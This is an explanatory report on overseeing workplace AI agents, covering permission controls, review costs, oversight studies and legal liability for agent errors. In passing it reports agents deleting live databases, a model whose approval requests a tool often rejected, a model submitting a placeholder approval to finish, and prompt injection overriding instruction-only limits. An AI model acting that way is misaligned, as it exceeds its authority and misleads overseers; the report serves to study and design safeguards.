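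A vendor's total, such as the 188 cases counted by the security company Cyera, is therefore best used as a list of cases to investigate. A company that sells protection against AI incidents has little reason to define them narrowly. Anyone relying on the total would need to check where the cases came from, whether an event covered by two articles was counted twice, whether laboratory tests were included, and how many cases involved a model's decision, which the Asana bug did not.

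Crane's post has the same problem on a smaller scale. He lists earlier accidents with Cursor, including a bug in its planning mode that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025, and concludes that "the pattern is clear". The list is good evidence that Cursor's safeguards had failed before, but it cannot show that Cursor fails more often than its competitors, because a popular tool can have more accidents even if it is safer per task.

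One careful report can show that a particular failure is possible and that a particular safeguard was missing. Railway needed only one case to justify adding an undo period, and did not have to determine why the agent acted as it did. Estimating how often agents delete live databases would require knowing the number of sessions in which they could have done so, including those where nothing went wrong.

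The Asana case has better numbers than most, but they are still not enough to calculate a rate. Asana said the bug affected around 1,000 accounts, and the company had more than 130,000 customer companies, according to Mashable (2025). Dividing these gives about 0.8%, but an account may not be the same as a company. The connector was also optional, so most customers may never have been at risk, and the share affected among those who had turned it on could have been far higher.

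## Ways of dividing permissions and review

Choosing safeguards in advance is harder than naming one that would have helped after an accident such as the PocketOS deletion, because each safeguard takes time or makes the assistant less useful. Most evidence about which to choose comes from design studies, in which researchers propose safeguards and try them on prepared tasks. These studies can show that a safeguard could work, but they are weak evidence that it works in an ordinary office.

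### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Strongest case for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Nothing happens without consent, and the prompt can show the exact values | Constant interruptions, which teach people to stop reading |
| A person approves a plan | One decision covers a whole job, while changing course is still cheap | The plan cannot include facts the agent has yet to look up |
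| An automated check decides | It can review every action without getting tired | It blocks some harmless work and may share the agent's blind spots |
| The company limits access in advance | The limit holds whatever the model writes | Somebody has to predict what the job needs, and a tight limit stops legitimate work |
| The agent acts and a person reviews afterwards | Nobody waits, and the reviewer can see actual results | Some harm is already done, and some of it is permanent |

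In the refund case, a supervisor could reasonably approve the plan "refund the second charge, then email the customer", and the assistant could still refund the wrong person. A plan also doesn't restrict the assistant unless the harness checks each later call against it.

Reviewing afterwards works better for the refund than for the email, because staff can cancel a refund until that night's payment run. How well it works also depends on how easily someone can check the result. In law, as Reid and colleagues point out, a qualified practitioner has to assess the output, so a law firm that reviews an agent's contracts afterwards will probably save less time than a software team would.

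Access limits are usually the best place to start, since they do not depend on a person or a model judging each action correctly. A company can then choose among the other arrangements for the actions those limits allow.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

A £100 refund limit that appears only in the assistant's instructions does not itself block larger refunds. Other text the model reads, such as an angry complaint or a prompt injection, can lead the model to ignore it. If the limit is built into the refund system, that text cannot change it.

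In *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), three models reviewed fictional company projects and could ask a tool for permission to approve some of them with conditions. The models could read the rules for these approvals, and the tool enforced them. It rejected 466 of 864 requests from Gemini 3.8 Flash, 40 of 394 from GPT-5.6 Luna and 14 of 216 from DeepSeek v4.1 Flash.

Gemini still reached the right decision in every review that Canale could score. Anyone who saw only those decisions would have overestimated how well the model followed the rules on its own. Some rejected requests were just incomplete, though, so 54% doesn't measure how often Gemini tried to exceed its authority.

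An enforced limit restricts only what it measures. A £100 cap does nothing about a £64 refund to the wrong person.

### Seven controls

| Control | Example of a business action | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: an account or agent gets only the access its task needs | An assistant that answers delivery questions can read orders but cannot issue refunds | It quotes the wrong order |
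| Separate identity: the agent has its own account | The ledger records an invoice change as "invoice agent, for J. Patel" | The new account has too much access |
| Preview: the system shows an action's effect before it happens | Before a price update, staff see "412 products change, 3 fall below cost" | Nobody reads it |
| Spending limit | An agent can order office supplies up to £200 an order and £1,000 a month | It buys the wrong supplies cheaply |
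| Delayed execution | Supplier payments leave at 6 p.m., and staff can cancel them until then | Nobody looks before 6 p.m. |
| Undo | Staff can restore a deleted customer record for 30 days | Colleagues act on the gap in the meantime |
| Separation of duties: no one person or agent controls every step | An agent enters a supplier's new bank details, and a finance employee confirms them before any payment | The employee confirms without checking |

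Least privilege limits both the tools an agent can use and the records it can use them on. The work-order system in *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) checks these separately. A store manager's role includes the tool for searching repair tickets, but the search returns only tickets from that manager's own store.

An agent that works through an employee's own connector has all her permissions and acts under her name. Giving the agent a separate identity can avoid this, but if ten people share an agent with broad access, a junior employee may use it to get records he could not open himself. It is safer to allow an action only if both the agent and the person who asked for it have permission to take it.

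Spending limits need to cap the total as well as each transaction. If the only limit is £100 per transaction, an assistant stuck in a loop could pay out £6,400 in a hundred refunds of £64.

Delaying an email before it is sent can give someone time to stop it, which is useful because an undo function could not recall it afterwards. However, a customer who needs an urgent reply has to wait longer every time, even when the email is correct.

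Separation of duties is an old accounting rule, and agents can weaken it without anyone noticing. If the finance employee confirms the bank details by asking her own assistant, which reads the same forged letter, the company's second step may not be an independent check.

### What a review is worth

A review pays for itself when

error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of the review.

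As an illustration, suppose 1% of actions contain an error, each error costs the company $500 and each review costs $1. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors saves an average of $4.50 per action (0.01 × 0.9 × 500), or $3.50 after the cost of the review. A reviewer who catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, saves $0.68, so the company loses $0.32 on each review. With these figures, a reviewer has to catch at least 20% of errors to cover the cost of the review.

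A rare, very large loss changes the answer. If one action in 100,000 also causes a loss of $2 million, the expected loss per action rises by $20, and the weaker reviewer now saves $3.40 for every $1 spent.

That average is misleading, however, because the reviews only slightly reduce the chance of a large loss. A company that takes 10,000 such actions a year has a 9.5% chance of at least one $2 million loss without review and an 8.3% chance with the weaker reviewer. The reviews save more than they cost on average, but the company would do better to make the $2 million action impossible, for example with a spending limit.

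The formula also leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing good actions. If a reviewer refuses 5% of good actions and each refusal costs $10 in delay, the average value of a review falls by about another $0.50.

Choosing what to review can matter more than finding better reviewers. Suppose a warning signal flags 10% of all actions, and those actions contain 60% of the errors. The error rate among flagged actions is then 6%, compared with 1% overall, and even the weaker reviewer saves $4.08 per review.

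### READY: the cheapest policy that meets a target

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), a method for finding the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target. READY measures the agent and its reviewers together, whereas pass^k measures the agent alone.

The researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, tried READY on 750 questions about hospital records. One type asks whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

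1. Each of 16 AI systems answered every question and stated its confidence.
2. On half of the cases, the researchers compared confidence thresholds. A policy accepts answers at or above its threshold and sends the rest to a person. They chose the threshold that needed the least review while reaching five percentage points above the target.
3. They froze that threshold and applied it to the other 375 cases.
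4. The policy qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability also reached the target.

The reliability of the whole arrangement is c × a + (1 − c) × h, where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had similar accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of the answers it did not send for review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

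The size of that gap is less certain than it looks, because a system that states only a few different confidence levels offers only a few thresholds. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. But Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold went well past the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

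GLM-5.2's policy did not qualify in the test on fresh cases. It sent only 10.9% of cases to a person and reached an estimated 76.2%, but its lower bound was 72.5%. The other 15 systems qualified, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every case to a person.

The main weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases, and the researchers simply assumed that people would get 90% of them right. When they assumed 80% instead, the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and targets, rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. Reviewers' accuracy could well be lower than usual, since they would receive the cases about which the systems were least confident.

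A target of 76% also allows almost one wrong answer in four. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a person, so these agents would save a hospital with that target very little review under this policy.

READY can add a limit on rare, large losses, such as a maximum for the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. But with 375 test cases, that average would depend on about four of them. In the main clinical results, every wrong answer counted as equally bad.

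To use READY for refunds, the shop would have to hold each refund until the policy accepts it. The assistant's stated confidence might not help much with the swapped digits, because it could be equally high for orders 7351 and 7315. A signal from the refund system, such as a mismatch between the complainant and the order's owner, would probably work better. READY could use this signal because it accepts any signal that ranks cases by risk.

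### Tools that search, preview and verify

Pan and Hou approach the problem from the tools. Ordinary business interfaces expect exact identifiers and return raw data, which suits a person choosing from a menu. Their Agent-First Tool API divides a tool's work into six steps. In the refund case, these would be:

1. **Search.** The assistant describes the order, and the tool returns possible matches with scores.
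2. **Resolve.** If no match is clear enough, the tool asks the assistant to choose.
3. **Preview.** The tool shows what would change and how risky it is.
4. **Execute.** The tool makes the change. If the same request arrives again within 24 hours, it returns the first result instead of paying twice.
5. **Verify.** The tool reads the record again and compares it with the request.
6. **Recover.** If something fails, the tool returns the cause and suggests corrections.

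Because the tool does the lookup, the model is less likely to invent or garble an order number, but it can still choose the wrong match. In Pan and Hou's example, a search for "downtown branch" returns two stores, with scores of 0.85 and 0.72, and the agent uses context to pick one. A preview that named the store would give somebody a chance to notice a wrong choice.

Before a tool runs, software outside the model checks that the request is correctly formed and that the role may use the tool and access the records. It then scores the risk. Each tool starts at low (0), medium (1), high (2) or critical (3), and the circumstances move it up or down. For instance, the risk rises one level if the action changes more than ten records, and another if it can't be undone. A final score of high or critical requires approval. The system saves the exact request, so the action that runs later is the one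 the approver saw.

The scoring rule could rate an irreversible change by a high-risk tool as only medium, which would let it run without approval. The rule subtracts one level if an action affects a single record and another if it is confined to the user's own store, so a change that meets both conditions would score 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1. The published factors also omit the amount of money involved. Developers can mark a tool as always needing approval, and they probably should for payments.

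Pan and Hou tested the design on 50 tasks in their own system, using one model, MiniMax-M2.7. They compared it with conventional interfaces, for which the model had full documentation and worked examples.

| | Conventional interface | Agent-First |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Errors from invented identifiers | 14 | 2 |
| Tasks needing human help | 11 | 3 |
| Average delay | 3.1 s | 4.6 s |
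| Average tokens (units of text processed) | 1,840 | 2,520 |

The 37.5% improvement that Pan and Hou report for the first row is relative. The success rate rose by 24 percentage points, from 64% to 88%, and with so few tasks the true gain could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 40 points. In a separate analysis in the same paper, they also claim that the design saves 1.3 seconds and 680 tokens per task, but in the experiment it used more of both.

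The experiment tested all the steps together, so it cannot show which ones helped. The large fall in identifier errors suggests that search and resolve accounted for much of the improvement. Only 25 of the system's 85 tools have a preview, and only five have all six steps. The experiment also did not test whether people who see the previews refuse more bad actions, which is the most important question for oversight.

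### Automating the approval step

Companies can also use software for part of the approval. Before a large company buys or builds a system, specialists in areas such as procurement, law and security often review the project in turn. Canale generated 300 fictional projects of this kind and had the three models do the reviews. A review passed only if its decision, problems found, required actions, supporting evidence and authorisation were all correct.

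| Reviewer | Single reviews passed | Projects with every review passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.2% | 24.7% |
| Ordinary program applying the rules | 100% | 100% |

The right-hand column is lower because each project had five or six reviews, and a project failed if any one of them failed. Most failures were not wrongful approvals. All 85 of Gemini's failures came from how it quoted evidence, for example copying two correct values in the wrong order. Luna and DeepSeek each wrongly approved one project review. Luna did not notice that a data-processing agreement was missing, and DeepSeek submitted a placeholder approval when it had to finish. A company can prevent DeepSeek's kind of error by treating every unfinished review as a refusal.

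The ordinary program had an easy task because it received the rules and facts in structured form, and the same rules determined the right answers. Still, the result shows that a company with policy and records this well structured does not need a language model to apply the policy. An ordinary program could apply the shop's rule "refund the second of two equal charges, up to £100", for example.

Canale made two versions of one project with identical text in all 26 Word documents. Only a data file differed, and it recorded whether somebody had completed the checks on the supplier. The right decision was to approve one version and send the other back for rework. No reviewer, human or machine, could have told which was which from the Word documents alone, and adding another reviewer would not have changed that.

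Partial automation may also save less work than the share of automated cases suggests. In one of Canale's examples, people still handle 20% of the cases, but these took twice as long as the average case and so made up 40% of the original work. If each now takes 50% longer, perhaps because the specialist has to reconstruct what the software did, these cases take 60% of the original hours. Checking samples of the automated cases and maintaining the system add more hours.

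Canale extends the calculation to a hypothetical workforce of 140 full-time reviewers, with software handling about 77% of the cases. The same workload then requires between 44 and 169 people, depending on how long the remaining cases take and how much checking, correction and upkeep the system needs. The scenarios are invented, and the study did not measure human reviewers or actual savings. A company considering such a system could start by timing its difficult cases, since they largely determine how much work is left.

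## Who answers for what an assistant does

Even good safeguards let some errors through. When people then ask who is responsible, they may mean who caused the error, who had a duty to prevent it, or who must pay for it. In the refund case, a support worker may have started the refund that went to a stranger, but her employer had the duty to check who owned the order, and it also bears the loss.

### One wrong refund, five parties

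The assistant pays £64 to a stranger because the model wrote order number 7351 instead of 7315. At least five parties played some part in the payment.

| Party | Part in the refund | What it could have done | Record that would show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support worker | Asked the assistant to deal with the complaint, and perhaps approved the refund | Noticed the swapped digits, if the prompt showed enough | The prompt as she saw it, her answer and the time she took |
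| Administrator | Gave the assistant access to every order | Required approval or narrowed the access | The settings in force that day and who chose them |
| Deployer (the shop) | Decided to let an assistant issue refunds | Compared the order's owner with the person complaining | Test results, written policy and earlier complaints |
| Application vendor | Built a refund tool that takes an order number from the model | Had ordinary code supply the number | The tool's version and any reports of known faults |
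| Model developer | Supplied the model that wrote the wrong number | Made such errors rarer and warned customers about them | The model's version, with its full input and output |

To find the cause, an investigator needs the arguments and results of every call. If find_order returned 7315 and the model then wrote 7351, the error came from the model's output. If find_order returned 7351, the error came from the shop's search or records.

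Deciding the question of duty requires records older than the log of the day's calls. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports on a discussion in Washington of liability for agents. A negligence claim there generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Whether the shop took reasonable precautions depends partly on what it knew beforehand, for example whether the assistant had mixed up orders during testing.

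Compensation depends on who lost what and on the contracts between the parties. The shop still owes the first customer her £64, and she does not have to find out who swapped the digits. The shop can ask the stranger to return the money, then try to recover any remaining loss from the vendor. In the United States, accountability for an agent generally falls on the company and its people, according to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026).

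### When the log names only the employee

Suppose the payment record shows a £64 refund on order 7351, made from the support worker's account at 14:02. The record would look the same if she had typed the amount herself, approved a prompt that showed it, or pressed a button on a page a colleague had commissioned. It would also look the same if she had been at lunch while the assistant worked under a standing permission. A manager who reads only this record will probably blame her in every case, although in the last one she had no chance to see the amount.

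Other companies may receive even less information. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* quotes Meta's statement that its shopping agent's browsing "will appear as your activity". The website records an ordinary customer session. Muse is a consumer product, but a supplier would have the same difficulty with any agent that used an employee's logged-in browser without identifying itself.

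Giving the agent its own account would help, but the log should also record whether a person, a rule or an automated check allowed each action, and what any person who allowed it saw. Even this may not be enough for very large systems. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that divides a task among thousands of others, so that no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. A shop whose assistant has four tools operates at a much smaller scale, so it has little excuse for not keeping the record.

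### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled on a false statement by the airline's chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused the claim, though one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

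The British Columbia tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

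Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The two fares in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total that the tribunal used, so the award seems slightly low.)

This was a small-claims case decided on written submissions, and the decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving no information about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it did not produce. A company that proved it had tested its chatbot carefully might do better, since the claim depended on negligence.

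More importantly for workplace assistants, the chatbot in Moffatt only gave false information and did not issue a refund or change a booking. If the shop's assistant tells the first customer that her money is coming when it has gone to someone else, that statement resembles the chatbot's. The payment raises other questions, such as who authorised it and whether the shop can get it back.

### Later rulings

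Most later rulings also concern statements. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German case about a chatbot that wrongly presented two cosmetic doctors as specialists. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm prohibited the claims and held the doctors, who were the company's managing directors, responsible for them, but it allowed an appeal. Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

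A Chinese court, by contrast, did not hold a developer to its chatbot's promise. A user asked the chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged it, the chatbot promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. Sixth Tone reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim because the chatbot could not make binding statements of intent and its developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. Neither side appealed against the January 2026 ruling, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

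The Hangzhou case is consistent with Moffatt. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to explain its own fares, whereas the Hangzhou chatbot offered its developer's money during a general conversation. A shop that sets up an assistant to settle complaints looks much more like Air Canada. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* expects customers to rely on apparent authority, the rule that a company may be bound when its own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for it. A court may also treat a company as having approved an unauthorised act afterwards if it knowingly keeps the benefit.

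The most prominent ruling about an agent's actions is Amazon v. Perplexity, which the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, decided on 4 August 2026. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon at a user's request. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise these visits, then sued under the federal anti-hacking law. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that the user was accessing the site and the assistant was a tool, so it lifted an order that had kept the assistant off Amazon.

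The decision concerned only a preliminary order and the meaning of "access" in one statute. It did not settle who pays if the assistant buys the wrong thing. EFF, a digital-rights group that had supported Perplexity's reading of the law, quotes the court's remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for such agents. The court left its ruling in place in September, but the lawsuit continues. On 1 December a judge allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

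The reasoning may not carry over to office connectors. Many of these connect the assistant vendor's servers directly to the other company's servers, and Ropes & Gray warns that this design could lead to a different result. Websites can still enforce their terms of service, so an employee whose agent ignores a supplier's ban on automated access could put her employer in breach of contract.

In Mobley v. Workday, job applicants claim that screening software sold to employers discriminated against them. The court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday, the vendor, acted as the employers' agent. "Agent" here means the company, not its software. The court has not found Workday liable on that theory, but the case could make vendors answerable to people with whom they have no contract.

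According to DLA Piper, California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. In the refund case, the shop could argue that the vendor was at fault for designing the tool badly, but not that the AI acted autonomously.

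None of these courts decided who must pay when a workplace assistant sends money to the wrong person.

### Contracts made by software

Suppose the shop's assistant is told to order 10 desk lamps from a supplier and orders 100. In the United States, the shop will probably have to honour the order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. It also attributes the software's acts to the person or company using it. Legislators wrote these rules long before language models, with automated ordering systems in mind.

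The Act's rule for mistakes helps the shop very little. It lets an individual escape an error made while dealing with someone else's software, if that software gave no chance to correct it and the individual reports it promptly. This protects a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website. Here the shop's own software made the error, so the shop would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Its case would be stronger if the supplier knew the order was wrong.

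The parties may also dispute the terms. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* points out that the buyer may never see the checkout page. The buyer's agreement might then lie in the original request, standing settings, the agent's own steps or the payment authorisation. Under English law, a seller must bring its terms sufficiently to the buyer's attention before the contract forms, according to Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026). It is unclear how well that rule works when only an assistant has read the terms.

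The shop should therefore keep a record of what it authorised the assistant to buy, because without one it cannot show that the order exceeded its instructions. It should also record what the assistant accepted, since it may not otherwise know which delivery charges or return rules it agreed to.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which build AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses. In offices, these include selecting job applicants, deciding on promotions and dismissals, allocating work according to people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring staff performance. Credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and decisions on public benefits also count as high-risk.

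A shop's assistant that handles refunds would not normally count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but using the same assistant to rank job applicants probably would. The Act makes exceptions for narrow or preparatory tasks, such as putting applications into a standard format, but not for systems that profile people. A company that repurposes a general assistant for a high-risk use can also become its legal provider and take on the heavier duties that providers have.

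Providers must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The Act specifically mentions automation bias. Deployers must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them
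- inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

So an employer cannot meet the duty by giving a junior recruiter an "Approve" button and no power to reject the ranking. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

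### When an approver does not count

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone credit or rejecting a job application can qualify, but refusing a £64 refund usually would not.

A company may still make such decisions automatically if a contract with the person requires it, if a law permits it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person explain their view, contest the decision and have a human reconsider it. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

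Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to a decision that a person has approved. European regulators' guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers the relevant data. Suppose an assistant proposes to reject 300 job applicants and a personnel officer confirms them all in ten minutes, or two seconds each. A regulator would have good reason to treat these decisions as solely automated, even though the log shows that a person approved each one.

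The EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case of December 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A vendor whose assistant scores applicants could therefore have duties under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though its customer sends the rejection letter.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed Britain's version of the law. It permits more automated decisions, with safeguards, but still treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Under either law, an approval log is weak evidence of review unless it also shows what the approver could see and how often approvers changed the outcome.

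### Official guidance on agents

Guidance on agents mostly applies these ideas in more practical detail. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends limiting an agent's access and autonomy in advance, allocating responsibility among the people and companies involved, and choosing which actions need human approval. It also advises checking that this oversight still works, since reviewers can come to trust the agent too much.

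In the same month, Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in its early views on agents that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, however independently those agents work. American cybersecurity and national-security agencies have also issued guidance, which the law firm Baker McKenzie interprets to mean that companies will have to govern, monitor and explain what their agents do.

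A court might use such guidance to judge which precautions were reasonable, so a company that ignored it could find it harder to deny negligence. The guidance does not itself determine who pays for an error.

### What the contracts shift to customers

Vendors' contracts often leave deployers with more of the risk than they might expect. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes terms that took effect on 30 October 2026 and place responsibility for AI errors entirely on business customers. A company accepts them by continuing to use Meta's products for business. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes a large provider's updated terms, presumably the same ones, which make the customer "solely responsible".

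The terms for ChatGPT Business Hub release OpenAI from certain claims arising from a company's Business Agent, a chatbot for that business. The first version seemed to release OpenAI from much more. OpenAI changed the wording on 18 November, hours after a reporter asked about it, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, whichever is less. A shop that pays $50 a month could recover at most $600, even if a beta feature sent out thousands of dollars in wrong refunds. Anthropic also doesn't have to cover claims that third parties bring over a beta service. Buyers have good reason to check whether a connector or agent feature is still in beta before letting it move money.

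Contracts can also require oversight. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, requires certain high-risk health, legal and financial uses to have a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows suspension for violations, so a customer that appoints an approver without that authority could lose access to the service.

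These terms divide losses between the vendor and its customer. They do not bind a shopper who never agreed to them, so the shop has to repay her first and may then be unable to recover the money from anyone else.

### The dispute over a named owner

Many companies respond to these uncertainties by naming a person who answers for each assistant. Without a named owner, the support team and the IT department may each assume that the other is monitoring wrong refunds. A named owner has a reason to count the errors and gives people with complaints somebody to contact. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, an opinion piece by a former trial lawyer who now builds AI, argues that companies lose control one decision at a time, as they move work away from a person without recording who is now responsible for it.

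The objection is that the named person may have had no real chance to prevent the error. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The experiments on permission prompts support this objection, since people approved many bad actions even when reviewing them was their only task.

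Arithmetic can show whether an owner has a real chance of catching errors. Suppose the shop makes a supervisor answerable for 1,200 refunds a day. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers took a median of 33 seconds per request with the most effective prompt. At that speed she would need about 11 hours a day to review every refund, and she would still miss some errors. Making her answerable would give the shop someone to discipline but would not make the refunds much safer.

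McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* divides accountability where a person leads the work. That person owns the output, and whoever configures the agents is accountable for their accuracy and guardrails. McKinsey expects the two roles to merge where agents lead. This is better than making one person answer for everything, though McKinsey advises companies on such structures and offers no evidence that they reduce errors. It could still be unfair to the support worker, who can reasonably answer for an email she read before it went out, but not for an order number when her screen did not show whose order it was.

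Reid and colleagues offer a fairer starting point by identifying who can act on each risk and acknowledging that some risks currently fall to nobody. In the refund case, the support worker would answer for what she asked and for anything the prompt plainly showed her. The head of customer service would answer for the missing ownership check and for how many refunds each person has to review, if he can change both. If only the IT department or the vendor can change the settings, holding him responsible just moves the blame from one person without control to another.
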